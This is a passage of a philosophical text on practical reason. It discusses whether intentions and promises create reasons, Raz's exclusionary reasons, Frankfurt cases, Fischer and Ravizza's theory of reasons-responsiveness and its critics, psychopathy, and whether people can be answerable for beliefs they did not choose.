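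Examples like this are probably the best evidence that coherence matters in its own right. In 2007 Broome was undecided, though Kolodny's arguments hadn't convinced him. According to the philosopher Nicholas Shackel, by 2013 Broome had come to hold that each requirement of rationality is a reason to comply with it, even though he had examined and rejected the arguments for this view. Even if Broome is right, the reason favours the whole conditional and doesn't give Rupert a reason to go to the chemist.

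### Why promises bind

Some commitments seem to create reasons for doing what one is committed to. Mintoff's *How can intentions make actions rational?* describes a case in which a man offers you thirty dollars now if you will mow his lawn for the ten weeks he is away. You sincerely agree and take the money. Before you agreed, mowing his lawn wasn't worth the effort. Afterwards it seems rational, though you already have the money and won't get any more for mowing.

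In the case of the lawn, you have both formed an intention and given your word, and either could be what makes the action rational. A puzzle devised by the philosopher Gregory Kavka in 1983 separates the two. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. The money will be in your account by morning, and you needn't drink the toxin to keep it. You make no promise to anyone. Kavka argued that you couldn't form the intention, because you know that by tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink. If he is right, an intention creates no reason by itself, and you have a reason in the case of the lawn because its owner now has a claim on you.

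Philosophers disagree about where this claim comes from. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that promising is a convention people keep up because it lets them rely on one another. Suppose Ines promises to help her sister Clara move house on Saturday. On later versions of Hume's view, Ines would be taking unfair advantage of a useful practice if she broke her promise. But staying at home would wrong Clara in particular, not just everyone who benefits from promising, and this view doesn't seem to explain why.

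According to T. M. Scanlon's account in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Ines must not let Clara down without Clara's consent or some special justification, because Clara wants to be sure of having help and Ines has knowingly led her to expect it. Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace replied that this account may be circular. Clara is sure of Ines's help only because she thinks the promise gives Ines a reason to turn up, but on Scanlon's account that reason depends on Clara's being sure.

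A third view is that a promise transfers authority. Ines used to be free to decide how to spend Saturday, and by promising she has given Clara a say. This explains why the promise can bind even if Clara doesn't trust her. Clara may have hired a removal firm because Ines has let her down before, but Ines should still turn up or ask to be released. It is less clear why saying a few words should transfer authority. Defenders usually answer that people have an interest in being able to bind themselves to one another.

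On all three views, the reason depends on something other than Ines's will, such as a fair practice or Clara's interests. Ines therefore can't release herself when she changes her mind, which answers Hobbes's worry about people who are bound only to themselves. This dependence also limits which promises create duties. If Rupert promises an accomplice that he will buy the poison, he doesn't acquire a duty to buy it, because neither of them had any right to decide what happens to his aunt. It remains a separate question whether a machine's promise could give anyone a claim on it.

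### Reasons that exclude other reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) that a promise gives someone both a reason to do what they promised and an "exclusionary reason", which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. On his view, if Ines has promised to be elsewhere, the fact that she would enjoy a day at home still counts in favour of staying there, but she shouldn't act on it.

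To illustrate the difference with invented weights, suppose that Clara's need for help is a reason of weight 5. In the first version, the promise adds a reason of weight 4. In the second, it adds no reason but excludes reasons to do with Ines's own enjoyment. In the third, it does both. The table compares the reasons for helping Clara with the reasons for whatever else Ines could do on Saturday.

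| What else Ines could do | No promise | Promise adds 4 | Promise excludes enjoyment | Promise does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a quiet day at home (7) | 5 to 7: stays home | 9 to 7: helps | 5 to 0: helps | 9 to 0: helps |
| Go to a concert (10) | 5 to 10: goes | 9 to 10: goes | 5 to 0: helps | 9 to 0: helps |
| Do a neighbour a small favour (6) | 5 to 6: does the favour | 9 to 6: helps | 5 to 6: does the favour | 9 to 6: helps |
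| Drive an injured friend to hospital (12) | 5 to 12: drives him | 9 to 12: drives him | 5 to 12: drives him | 9 to 12: drives him |

Raz thought that a promise both adds weight to the promised act and excludes some competing reasons, such as enjoyment. If Ines's promise only added weight, a good enough concert would always defeat it. Excluding enjoyment makes the quality of the concert irrelevant, but if the promise did only that, a slightly more pressing favour would be enough to release her from her word. The promise still gives way to the injured friend, whose need it neither excludes nor outweighs.

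This matches how people tend to think about promises, but critics can ask how anyone decides which reasons a promise excludes. Most people would forgive Ines if she missed the move for the only interview she was ever likely to get for the job she wanted. Raz could say that the promise excludes her enjoyment but not her career. If it stops excluding her interests whenever they become important enough, though, exclusion starts to look like a form of weighing. His best answer is probably that Ines shouldn't have to work out each Saturday morning whether something has become important enough, because Clara wanted the promise to settle the matter.

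Raz thought that decisions exclude reasons too, since a person who has decided stops deliberating. Bratman's view of plans is similar. On his account, a plan screens out options that conflict with it and sets the next problem to solve, such as where to find margarine, but doesn't add weight to an option. A decision can't always have this authority, though. If Rupert's decision excluded the reasons against killing his aunt, bootstrapping would be even easier. Whether there is reason to treat a matter as closed depends on what reopening it would involve. If Ines knows that she reasons badly when she can smell pizza, she has a good reason not to reconsider her principles in a pizzeria, but not to ignore new evidence about dairy farming the next morning.

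### Chang on willing

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013) that people can sometimes create reasons just by willing. They can do this when the reasons they didn't create, which she calls "given" reasons, fail to settle what to do.

Suppose Ines wants to make a regular donation and is torn between a sanctuary for old donkeys and a group that campaigns against factory farming. The given reasons for each may be equally strong. Chang thinks they may instead be "on a par", which means the options are comparable but neither better nor equal. One test is to improve one option slightly. If the two were equal, a matching donation of five pounds to the sanctuary would make it the better choice. If Ines still reasonably feels that neither is better, they weren't equal. When the options are on a par, Chang says, Ines can put her will behind the donkeys and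 make their needs a reason *for her*, and from then on she can have more reason to support the sanctuary than the campaign.

Since the will has this power only where given reasons run out, it can't create a reason for Rupert, whose given reasons are overwhelmingly against him. Nor can it make the mistaken choice of pottery over Spanish correct. Chang's view therefore avoids the worst forms of bootstrapping. But Ines may simply have chosen, without creating a reason. In ten years, she will know the donkeys by name, and the sanctuary will count on her donation. These facts will give her reasons, but her will alone won't have produced them. In the first week, she seems free to switch to the campaign if she loses interest. If her will created a reason, it could presumably remove it. Chang's view is most plausible for commitments such as marriage or raising a child, where someone who felt free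 to switch in the first week would hardly count as committed. But in those cases another person usually has a claim on the committed person too.

### What the agent has to respond to

Fleig-Goldstein's example is persuasive because a good reason supports Ines's commitment. If she is right about animals, their suffering counts against eating the pizza whether or not she has made a commitment. Adding the commitment as another reason of the same kind would count that suffering twice. To see what a commitment contributes by itself, we need one that no good reason supports, such as a man's resolution never to eat yellow food. He is incoherent if he orders an omelette while still holding the resolution, but it is hard to find any reason against ordering it.

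Korsgaard would disagree, because on her view a practical identity is a source of reasons. Cohen challenged her with the case of a Mafioso whose identity requires him to do something hideous. She replied that his obligation is in a sense real, but that if he reflected further he would find that he ought to give up the role. She thus accepts a little bootstrapping and then relies on better reasons to remove it. It is simpler to say that the Mafioso's identity requires him to make his actions and ideals consistent, and that he should do so by changing his ideals.

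Having an intention or a principle therefore requires an agent to be coherent, but the reasons for acting on it have to come from elsewhere. A responsible agent must be able to notice when her attitudes clash and work out which of them to give up. Someone who could only reason from ends to means would buy the poison and be perfectly coherent in doing so. Beliefs are similar. When Ines's friend sees that his claims about the soup conflict, he can work out which one to withdraw only by looking at the evidence.

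Participants in a practice can also withdraw from it. In his reply to Noordhof (in Pedrini et al.), Millar even allows that an officer in a corrupt police force might do well to stay and break its rules from within. The officer's commitment to the rules means that he needs a good reason to break them, not that he must follow them. If other participants have relied on him and kept to fair rules themselves, they may also have a claim against him, which he would need to consider separately.

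A promise is harder to get out of. Ines can't resolve a clash between her promise and her plans for Saturday by losing interest in Clara's move. She has to recognise that Clara has a claim that only Clara can waive, and she has to disregard the concert but still take the injured friend into account. If she takes him to hospital, the claim doesn't disappear, so she should ring Clara and probably offer to help unpack on Sunday.

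## What does it take to be responsive to reasons for action?

If Ines goes to a concert on Saturday and leaves Clara to move house alone, Clara will probably resent it. She would stop resenting it if she learned that someone had locked Ines in her flat. This seems to support the principle that people are accountable only for what they could have avoided. In 1969 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt attacked this principle with a kind of example now called a Frankfurt case.

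In a version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones shoots Smith. Another man, Black, wanted this to happen and was ready to make Jones do it if Jones showed any sign of deciding against it. Jones showed no such sign and shot Smith for his own reasons, so Black never had to act. Because of Black, Jones couldn't have avoided shooting Smith, but he seems just as much to blame as he would have been without Black.

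Robert Kane, Carl Ginet and David Widerker, among others, objected that Black has to rely on some sign that comes before Jones's decision. Perhaps Jones blushes when he is about to relent. If the sign is infallible, something had already determined Jones's decision before he made it, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility won't agree that he is to blame. If the sign is fallible, Jones might decide to spare Smith before Black can stop him, so he could have done otherwise. Fischer (2006) answers in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* that an involuntary blush is too slight an alternative to matter. If Jones wouldn't be responsible without alternatives, the mere possibility of blushing couldn't make him responsible, and Fischer compares thinking otherwise to alchemy. This answer works better for the infallible sign than for the fallible one, since a real chance of deciding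 to spare Smith is much more than a blush. But even people who reject Frankfurt's conclusion can agree that Jones's guilt depends a lot on how he came to shoot, in which Black played no part.

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish two kinds of control. Regulative control is the ability to choose and act otherwise. Guidance control depends on the process that actually produced the act, which they call a mechanism, so an agent can have it without having been able to do otherwise. A mechanism might be ordinary deliberation or a hypnotist's suggestion. In their view, responsibility requires guidance control, and an agent has it when the act comes from the agent's own mechanism and that mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons.

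### Weak, strong and moderate responsiveness

Whether a mechanism is responsive depends partly on what it would do in other situations. Fischer and Ravizza imagine situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates and there is sufficient reason to do otherwise. They then ask whether the agent would recognise that reason and whether she would act on it. They consider three standards:

- **Strong responsiveness:** if there were sufficient reason to do otherwise and the same kind of mechanism operated, the agent would recognise the reason and do otherwise because of it.
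- **Weak responsiveness:** there is at least one possible situation in which the agent does this.
- **Moderate responsiveness:** the agent recognises such reasons, including some moral ones, in an intelligible pattern of situations, and in at least one situation does otherwise because of such a reason.

These situations don't have to be open to the agent. When we test Jones's deliberation, we imagine him deliberating without interference, because if Black stepped in, a different mechanism would produce the act. Jones's deliberation can therefore be responsive to reasons even though he could not have spared Smith.

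Strong responsiveness is too strict a requirement for responsibility. Suppose Ines knows that she should help Clara but goes to the concert because she can't bring herself to miss it. She has sufficient reason to do otherwise but doesn't act on it, so her mechanism isn't strongly responsive. The same is true of anyone who knowingly acts against sufficient reason. If responsibility required strong responsiveness, nobody could be to blame for knowingly doing wrong.

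Weak responsiveness is too low a standard, because an agent can meet it by responding in a single bizarre situation. Michael McKenna imagines someone whose decision about helping a man depends on whether the man is wearing a Yankees cap. Adding other triggers, such as a smell of garlic or a Beatles song, wouldn't make the pattern less perverse. Fischer and Ravizza call this the "problem of strange patterns", and *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* illustrates it with a shoplifter who meets the weak standard but doesn't seem responsible on that basis.

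Moderate responsiveness avoids both problems by setting a stricter requirement for receptivity (recognising reasons) than for reactivity (acting on them). In *A Problem for Guidance Control*, Todd and Tognazzini (2008) illustrate receptivity with the example of someone who pays $50 to hear the Los Angeles Philharmonic. If she would recognise that $5 million was too much for a ticket but not that $6 million was, her understanding of prices would be faulty. Recognising that single price as excessive wouldn't be enough to make her responsible for buying the ticket.

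Four invented buyers illustrate how the three standards differ. Each pays $50 for a ticket, and $1,000, $5,000 and $10,000 would be far too much for any of them. Except where indicated in the table, they also recognise moral reasons, for instance that they shouldn't buy a ticket stolen from someone else in the queue.

| Buyer | Sees that the price is too high | Declines because of it | Strong | Weak | Moderate |
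|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | At all three prices | At all three prices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Impulsive | At all three prices | Only at $10,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Erratic | Only at $5,000 | Only at $5,000 | No | Yes | No |
| Compulsive | At all three prices | Never, and no other reason would stop her | No | No | No |

Fischer and Ravizza test whether the erratic buyer's pattern of choices has an explanation by imagining an interview, in which a sane and reasonable person who understands her values and beliefs tries to make sense of the pattern. If she thinks the number five is cursed, the interviewer will understand why she balks at $5,000. But the pattern also has to show that she is in touch with reality, so believing in the curse isn't enough to make her responsive to reasons. An agent doesn't have to recognize every reason, since everyone misses some, and Fischer and Ravizza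 leave it to judgement how much regularity to demand.

Fischer and Ravizza demand far less of reactivity than of receptivity because they think reactivity is "all of a piece". In their view, a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any such reason. The impulsive buyer's refusal at $10,000 therefore shows that she could also have refused at $1,000, and we can hold her responsible if she spends her rent money on a ticket. The reason she reacts to needn't even be a moral one. They don't make the same claim about receptivity, since people can recognize some reasons but not others.

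An agent can also be responsible for something she did while unresponsive to reasons. A driver may be too drunk to respond to reasons when he hits a cyclist, but we can trace the crash to his decision to start drinking, when he was sober and knew he would be driving. This extension, which Fischer and Ravizza call tracing, covers many cases of negligence and addiction.

### Making the mechanism one's own

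A responsive mechanism also has to belong to the agent. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, she makes it hers by "taking responsibility" for it. She must see herself as the source of her behaviour, in the sense that her choices have effects in the world. She must accept that she is a fair target of the reactive attitudes because of how she uses this power. And she must base both views appropriately on the evidence. Children normally come to meet these conditions gradually. A girl who breaks her sister's toy finds that her sister is angry with her, and in time she learns that such anger is sometimes fair.

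Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, use the examples of an addict and a sailor to defend the claim that being responsible depends on how an agent sees herself. The addict knows that he can't resist his craving, so he takes the drug without a struggle. The sailor knows that his rudder is broken, so he lets the boat drift. Both have become passive about what happens, and they lack a kind of "self-engagement" that Fischer and Ravizza think responsibility requires. Fischer and Ravizza admit that this intuition is hard to argue for.

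Alfred Mele objected with the example of Phil, a philosopher who has concluded that nobody is ever responsible for anything. Phil still cares about his own and other people's welfare, and he thinks that praise and blame are useful for influencing behaviour. But he doesn't regard himself as a fair target of resentment, so on the original theory he isn't one. Fischer and Ravizza accepted this result in 2000, but by 2006 Fischer was willing to drop the second condition. He noticed that the addict and the sailor fail the first condition, because they don't see their choices as making a difference, while Phil fails only the second. Dropping it seems right, since otherwise a thief could escape blame by coming to believe that nobody is responsible for anything.

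Mele also asked about an isolated community of beings who have no emotions but want others to do well and have beliefs about what they morally ought to do. If they don't know what resentment is, they can't see themselves as fair targets of it. Fischer and Ravizza replied by pointing to another view of responsibility, the "ledger" view, on which a responsible agent is one whose conduct others can fittingly judge right or wrong. The emotionless beings would then only have to see themselves as open to such judgements. So even a theorist who keeps the second condition can state it without mentioning feelings.

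The ownership condition is also meant to exclude people whose mechanisms someone else has secretly implanted, at least until they find out and accept them. Philosophers disagree about whether a designer's influence always rules out ownership.

### Is one reaction enough?

Mele's other challenge concerned Fred, who is so afraid of leaving his house that he hasn't left it for ten years. His family have tried persuasion and all kinds of incentives. When his daughter gets married, he stays at home. But Fred is even more afraid of fire, and if his house had been burning on the day of the wedding, he would have run outside and gone to the ceremony. So there is a possible situation in which he recognises sufficient reason to leave and acts on it. Fischer and Ravizza's theory therefore implies that he is responsible for missing the wedding, even if he isn't responsible for having the phobia.

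The main question is whether reacting to the fire shows that Fred could have reacted to the wedding. It does if reactivity is all of a piece. Many commentators doubt that it is, including, according to Todd and Tognazzini, Gary Watson, Derk Pereboom and McKenna. The doubt seems justified, because a woman who lifts a car off her trapped child hasn't shown that she could lift one whenever she had a good reason to.

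Fischer and Ravizza replied that being responsible for something is different from being blameworthy for it. People can be responsible for morally neutral acts. They wouldn't blame Fred, but they call him responsible to distinguish him from someone whose urge is literally irresistible, or whose brain a scientist controls with electrodes. This verdict on Fred is reasonable, but Mele's readers were worried about blame. If one reaction to a fire is enough for responsibility, we need a further standard to decide whether a person is to blame.

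Fischer and Ravizza could have given another answer, because they allowed in their book that an unusually strong incentive may give someone so much extra energy or focus that a different mechanism takes over. If a fire has this effect on Fred, his reaction is no evidence about the mechanism that kept him at home. This answer would excuse Fred, but it would mean giving up the idea that one dramatic reaction proves much.

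Most later proposals require stronger reactivity. McKenna suggested in 2005 that the agent should react in more than one situation, though still across a narrower range than receptivity requires. He concedes that it is hard to say how much weaker reactivity may be than receptivity. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* argues for a much stronger requirement than Fischer and Ravizza's. Fischer was open to "spheres of responsiveness", in which reactions in the outer spheres, such as Fred's to the fire, might not show enough responsiveness for moral responsibility. He acknowledged that the borders might be hard to draw.

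If there is no sharp border, responsibility may come in degrees. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, compare two friends who promise to pick you up from the airport and don't turn up. Marcia has been depressed and couldn't get herself off the couch. Thomas wanted to watch a film he had already seen many times. Both would have got up to escape a fire or collect a million dollars. But Thomas would also have got up if he had felt slightly less lazy or if there had been nothing much on television, while Marcia would have needed something like the fire or the million. Coates and Swenson conclude that Marcia is less responsible, because the nearest possible situation in which she reacts to a reason to get up is much less like the actual one than it is for Thomas.

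This explains Fred's case well, but it needs careful handling because unlikely events sometimes come very close to happening. Suppose a lottery official tried to ring Marcia that morning to offer her the million, but got one digit of her number wrong. She would have got off the couch if the official had dialled correctly, yet her depression was no easier to overcome. Coates and Swenson can reply that they are comparing only the causal sequences leading to the act. A sequence in which Marcia is offered a million dollars is still very different from one in which a friend is waiting at an airport. The comparison then depends roughly on how much stronger the reason would have to be for her to act.

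Receptivity comes in degrees too. In another of their examples, Alexandra, 14, and Davis, 37, have each robbed a convenience store. Noticing the security camera would have deterred either of them, so they are about equally reactive. But Alexandra's appreciation of moral reasons is less developed, which makes her less responsible. The same reasoning seems to make a bigot less responsible for cruelty to people whose claims he doesn't recognise. Tracing can avoid this result if he became a bigot by ignoring evidence and shouting down anyone who objected. If he never had a chance to learn better, it is more plausible that he is less responsible.

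### Mechanisms, agents and actual causes

All these verdicts depend on holding the mechanism fixed, and nobody has given a precise account of when two mechanisms are the same. Coates and Swenson describe Marcia's mechanism as "depressed practical reasoning". If we described it just as practical reasoning, we could imagine it operating on a day when she wasn't depressed, and she would look as responsive as Thomas. If we described mechanisms so narrowly that they included every detail of a person's brain and surroundings, then in a deterministic world each mechanism would always produce the same act, and nobody would be responsive to reasons.

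Fischer and Ravizza admit that they have no worked-out theory of when two processes count as the same kind. They rely on what seems natural and ask readers to check that they do so consistently. Most people would agree that ordinary deliberation is a different kind of process from deliberation a scientist steers with electrodes. That agreement is enough for the Frankfurt cases, but it doesn't settle how to describe a depressed person or a man with a phobia. McKenna has suggested that the standards might come from how morally competent people interpret the good or ill will in one another's actions.

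In *Reasons-Responsiveness, Agents, and Mechanisms* (2013), McKenna argued for attributing responsiveness to agents rather than mechanisms, since Jones, not his deliberation, sees reasons and acts on them. This simplifies the theory but brings back the difficulty that led Fischer and Ravizza to mechanisms. With Black standing by, Jones would have shot Smith no matter how good his reasons not to, so in that sense Jones wasn't responsive.

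One answer is to ask what Jones would do with his own abilities if nobody interfered. The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin and others argue similarly about abilities to choose and act, and conclude that Jones *could* have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with Fischer and Ravizza's more cautious view that such imagined situations show the control Jones exercised in shooting, not what else he was free to do. Either way, we still have to decide which features of the agent to hold fixed, since Marcia would still be Marcia without her depression.

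Carolina Sartorio, in *Causation and Free Will* (2016), tries to explain responsiveness by the actual causes of an act, and she counts absences of reasons among those causes. If Ines helps Clara on Saturday, part of the cause is that Clara needs help, and another part may be that no injured friend needs a lift to hospital. Jones may shoot partly because no police officer is watching. The officer's absence can be a cause even though Black would have made Jones shoot in front of an officer, because an effect doesn't always depend on its cause. If two children throw stones at a window and the first stone breaks it, that stone caused the damage even though the second would have broken the window a moment later.

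Sartorio's theory explains why Black's presence makes no difference to Jones's responsibility, since it doesn't change the actual causes of his action. Some philosophers doubt that an absence can cause anything. Fred's case also remains a problem, because the absence of a fire was presumably one of the causes of his staying at home. The theory has to say which absences an agent must be sensitive to, or how many, and this is very close to the question of how many situations an agent must react in.

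### Competence and fair opportunity

Susan Wolf's *Freedom within Reason* (1990) puts moral reasons at the centre of responsibility. On her "Reason View", a responsible agent is able to act in accordance with the True and the Good. It follows that blame requires that the agent could have done otherwise, but praise does not. If someone's psychology makes it impossible for him to do what reason requires, it would be unreasonable to blame him. But suppose Ines helps Clara, and cares about her so much that she couldn't have let her down. Wolf thinks Ines still deserves praise, since an ability to act unreasonably would add nothing to her freedom.

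Wolf has to explain how anyone could have done otherwise if physical laws determine everything people do. She answers that physical determination doesn't imply psychological determination. Jones's values and desires might not determine whether he shoots, even if the particles in his brain do. Critics can reply that Jones has no more control over his particles than over his character.

In *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* (2013), David Brink and Dana Nelkin avoid some of these difficulties by starting from the excuses that courts and ordinary people accept. On their view, a responsible agent needs normative competence, which combines a cognitive ability to recognise reasons with a volitional ability to bring her will into line with them. These are versions of receptivity and reactivity, but Brink and Nelkin treat them as equally important, so they wouldn't give a single reaction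 to a fire as much importance as Fischer and Ravizza do.

Criminal law has been inconsistent on the same issue. The M'Naghten rules, which English judges laid down in 1843, excuse an insane defendant who didn't know what he was doing or didn't know that it was wrong. They don't excuse one who knew both but couldn't stop himself. The American Model Penal Code of 1962 also excuses a defendant who lacks "substantial capacity" to conform his conduct to the law. That wording treats competence as a matter of degree, although the verdict must still either excuse the defendant or not.

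Brink and Nelkin add a condition about the agent's situation. A cashier who empties the till at gunpoint may be as competent as anyone, and she responds very well to her reasons. But the robber has deprived her of a fair opportunity to do anything else. Brink and Nelkin use fair opportunity to explain why competence and situation both matter. It is unfair to blame someone who couldn't see or act on the reasons against what she did, or someone whom others left no acceptable choice.

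*Criminal Responsibility Reconsidered* (2023) questions whether fairness adds anything to the more specific conditions. Fairness may not affect many verdicts, but it helps explain why those conditions belong together. Husak's *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?* (2025) raises a more troublesome objection, that Brink's theory can't explain why ignorance of wrongdoing matters. Before she read about farming, Ines ate beef like everyone she knew. If she is right about animals, she was acting wrongly, and she was intelligent enough to work this out and free to stop. Many people would still think that her ignorance counts in her favour. Brink could reply that she lacked a fair opportunity, because nothing had prompted her to ask whether eating beef was wrong. But then opportunity depends on what she could reasonably have been expected to notice, as well as on her capacities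 and on interference by others.

### The psychopath

Ines could have come to see the reasons she was missing, but perhaps some people never could. Todd and Tognazzini imagine a man called Tony, who slaps you to amuse his friend. Tony can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them but, inexplicably, he can't recognise yours. Since regular receptivity tolerates some gaps, Fischer and Ravizza's theory seems to make him responsible for slapping you, even though he couldn't have seen what was wrong with it. If Fischer and Ravizza say instead that Tony's pattern of recognition isn't intelligible, then he isn't responsible for slapping another person, Jessica, either, although he knows that her pain is a reason not to.

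One repair holds that anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise all reasons of that type. If someone admits that he shouldn't have broken his promise to Jim, we won't believe him when he claims to see nothing wrong with breaking one to Jill. But we can redescribe Tony as blind to everyone's pain and able to recognise every other kind of reason. He then fits this principle but still can't recognise the only reason against slapping you. Todd and Tognazzini therefore also require that the same mechanism be able, in some possible situation, to recognise the specific reason that counted against the act.

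This second version of Tony is closer to a psychopath. Psychologists call a combination of traits that includes callousness, manipulativeness and lack of remorse psychopathy. Suppose a fraudster with these traits persuades a widow to hand over her savings. He knows that fraud is illegal, that she will be distressed and that other people will call it wrong. He would stop at once if he thought the police were watching, but her distress matters to him only because she might complain. He is receptive to reasons of self-interest and reacts to them skilfully. This is why Fischer and Ravizza hold that moral responsibility requires receptivity to some *moral* reasons. If the fraudster can't recognise any, then on their view he isn't morally responsible for the fraud.

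A different fraudster might see that the widow's distress counts against cheating her, but not care enough to stop. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, this second man is responsible, because he recognises the reason (receptivity) and his caution around the police shows that he can react to reasons (reactivity). *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) objects that psychopathy divides both capacities, each of which it argues depends on at least two sub-systems. If so, a man might be able to act on reasons of self-interest but unable to act on moral ones. His caution around the police, like Fred's flight from the fire, would then not show that he can react to other kinds of reasons.

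The article also argues that Fischer and Ravizza's earlier replies appeal to internalism. Internalists hold, roughly, that nobody can sincerely judge that something is morally required without being at least somewhat motivated to do it. On that view, a man completely unmoved by the widow's distress hasn't recognised it as a moral reason, so his lack of receptivity is enough to explain his failure, without appealing to reactivity. But internalism is controversial. Depressed people sometimes seem to know what they ought to do but feel no inclination to do it.

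Experiments haven't settled which of the two fraudsters is more realistic. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair asked ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British secure hospitals about moral transgressions, such as hitting someone, and conventional ones, such as talking in class. Most people think hitting would still be wrong if the rules allowed it, but talking in class wouldn't be. The psychopaths tended to treat both kinds as wrong regardless of the rules. Blair suspected that they couldn't tell the two apart and wanted to make a good impression. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues reduced the incentive to impress by telling prisoners how many of the listed acts were moral violations. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse at identifying the moral violations.

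Aharoni's result suggests that many psychopaths know which acts other people consider immoral, but they may still see no reason to avoid those acts. An atheist can learn to sort foods into kosher and non-kosher perfectly without thinking he has any reason to avoid pork. To find out whether someone recognises moral reasons, we would want to know how he weighs them when nobody is checking, and whether he can extend them to cases he has learned no rule for.

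Some philosophers think blame doesn't require the ability to appreciate reasons. Matthew Talbert has argued that the widow can fittingly blame the fraudster because what he did expressed contempt for her, whether or not he could see things differently. Brink and Nelkin have a useful reply, which draws on Watson's distinction between attributability and accountability. An act is attributable to an agent if it reflects the quality of her will, as the fraud certainly does. She is accountable for it only if she could also have appreciated the reasons against it. The widow may rightly despise the fraudster, avoid him and support locking him up. But resentment also carries the demand for regard that Strawson described, and there is something futile about addressing that demand to a man who can't understand it. Real psychopaths probably vary in how well they fit this description.

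### The conditions as a checklist

With these amendments, an agent is accountable for an action if it meets the following conditions. Beliefs need separate treatment because people don't normally choose them.

1. **Actual process.** The action came from the agent's own recognition and weighing of reasons, or from habits open to them. It doesn't matter what a bystander like Black would have done.
2. **Regular receptivity.** With the same kind of mechanism operating, the agent would recognise sufficient reasons to do otherwise in a pattern that a sane observer could understand.
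3. **Moral receptivity.** Some of those reasons are moral, and the agent treats them as reasons, not just as facts about what other people disapprove of.
4. **Receptivity to the actual reason.** The agent could have recognised the particular reason that counted against this action.
5. **Reactivity.** The agent would act on such reasons in a reasonable range of situations. Fischer and Ravizza require only one, but Fred's case suggests that this is too few.
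6. **Ownership.** On the basis of evidence, the agent sees its choices as making a difference in the world. In the original theory, it also sees itself as a fair target of the reactive attitudes.
7. **Opportunity.** Nobody has used threats or similar interference to deprive the agent of a fair chance to act well.
8. **Knowledge.** The agent knew what it was doing, or could reasonably have been expected to find out.

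Receptivity and reactivity come in degrees, so an agent may be partly accountable, as Alexandra and Marcia are. An agent that lacked these capacities when it acted may still be accountable through tracing if it knowingly caused its own incapacity.

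## Can an agent be answerable for beliefs it did not choose?

In *The Deontological Conception of Epistemic Justification* (1988), the American philosopher William Alston argued that people can't believe things at will. He asked his readers to imagine being offered $500 million to believe, right now, that the United States is still a British colony. They could say that they believed it, and for that much money they might act as if they did for the rest of their lives, but they couldn't start believing it just by deciding to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024), most contemporary authors agree that people have no such direct control over their beliefs.

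Yet people criticise one another's beliefs much as they criticise actions. If Ines believed that her horoscope accurately predicted her future, her friends would say that she ought not to. The philosopher Conor McHugh, in *Attitudinal Control*, presents the puzzle as four claims that are each plausible but can't all be true:

1. Norms about what people ought to do govern beliefs as well as actions.
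2. If such norms govern beliefs, people can be responsible for their beliefs.
3. Being responsible for beliefs requires the same kind of control over them as people have over their actions.
4. People don't have that kind of control over their beliefs.

Nobody has a duty not to have a headache, presumably because headaches are outside our control. Alston thought beliefs are also outside our control and gave up the first claim, while McHugh gives up the third.

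### Alston's argument against duties to believe

Alston relied on the principle that "ought" implies "can", and he took "can" to require voluntary control. Elsewhere he wrote that rules permitting or prohibiting beliefs seem to presuppose that people have effective voluntary control over their beliefs. He then examined the kinds of control people have over other things.

You have direct control over picturing a pink elephant, because you can do it just by deciding to. The $500 million offer suggests that nobody controls beliefs in this way. Turning on a light also depends on things outside you, but you can still do it right away. Some beliefs may seem similar, since, as the philosopher Richard Feldman has pointed out, if you want to believe that the lights are off, you can switch them off. But you are controlling the lights, and your belief just follows the evidence. Over months, people can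 also influence their beliefs by choosing what to read and whom to spend time with. Blaise Pascal, for example, advised those who wanted to believe in God to attend mass and take holy water. Alston thought that such projects fail too often to count as control.

He still held that some beliefs are justified and others aren't. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* (2011), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, explains that he judged beliefs by the goals of believing what is true and not believing what is false. He also considered whether a belief might be justified if the person reached it without neglecting any duty to gather evidence or think carefully, since people can choose to do those things. But someone who grew up among astrologers might investigate as diligently as anyone could ask and still have poor grounds for trusting her horoscope.

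According to a serious objection in the handout, whatever persuades us that "ought" implies "can" should also persuade us that "reason" implies "can". If "can" means "can voluntarily", then nobody ever has a reason to believe anything. A packet that lists beef fat would give Ines no reason to believe the soup is unsuitable for her. This is hard to accept, so Alston's sense of "can" is probably too narrow for beliefs.

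In *Evidentialism* (1985), Feldman and Earl Conee describe someone who sees that the lights are on and can't help believing it. Her belief is clearly justified, whether or not she controls it. Alston could agree, because people assess many things that nobody controls. An optician can call a man's eyesight poor without blaming him. To show that people are answerable for their beliefs, we need to explain how a false belief differs from poor eyesight.

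Some philosophers reply that people do choose their beliefs when the evidence is inconclusive. Carl Ginet's example is a driver, fifty miles from home, who decides to believe that she locked her front door. Nickel (2010), in *Voluntary Belief on a Reasonable Basis*, argues that adequate but inconclusive evidence leaves a person free to believe or to suspend judgement. Alston would say that the driver has only decided to act as if the door were locked. Even if Ginet and Nickel are right, this freedom can't explain responsibility for belief in general. People are most clearly at fault when they believe something against overwhelming evidence, and then the evidence leaves them no such choice.

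Alston treated the inability to believe at will as a fact about human psychology. The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought it would hold for any believer. He argued that to believe something is to take it to be true, so nobody could regard a state as her belief while knowing she had acquired it regardless of its truth. Jonathan Bennett replied by imagining a people called the Credamites, who can occasionally will themselves to believe something for which they have some evidence, but who immediately forget having done so. His example may show that believing at will is possible, but only if the believer doesn't know she has done it.

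### Settling a question

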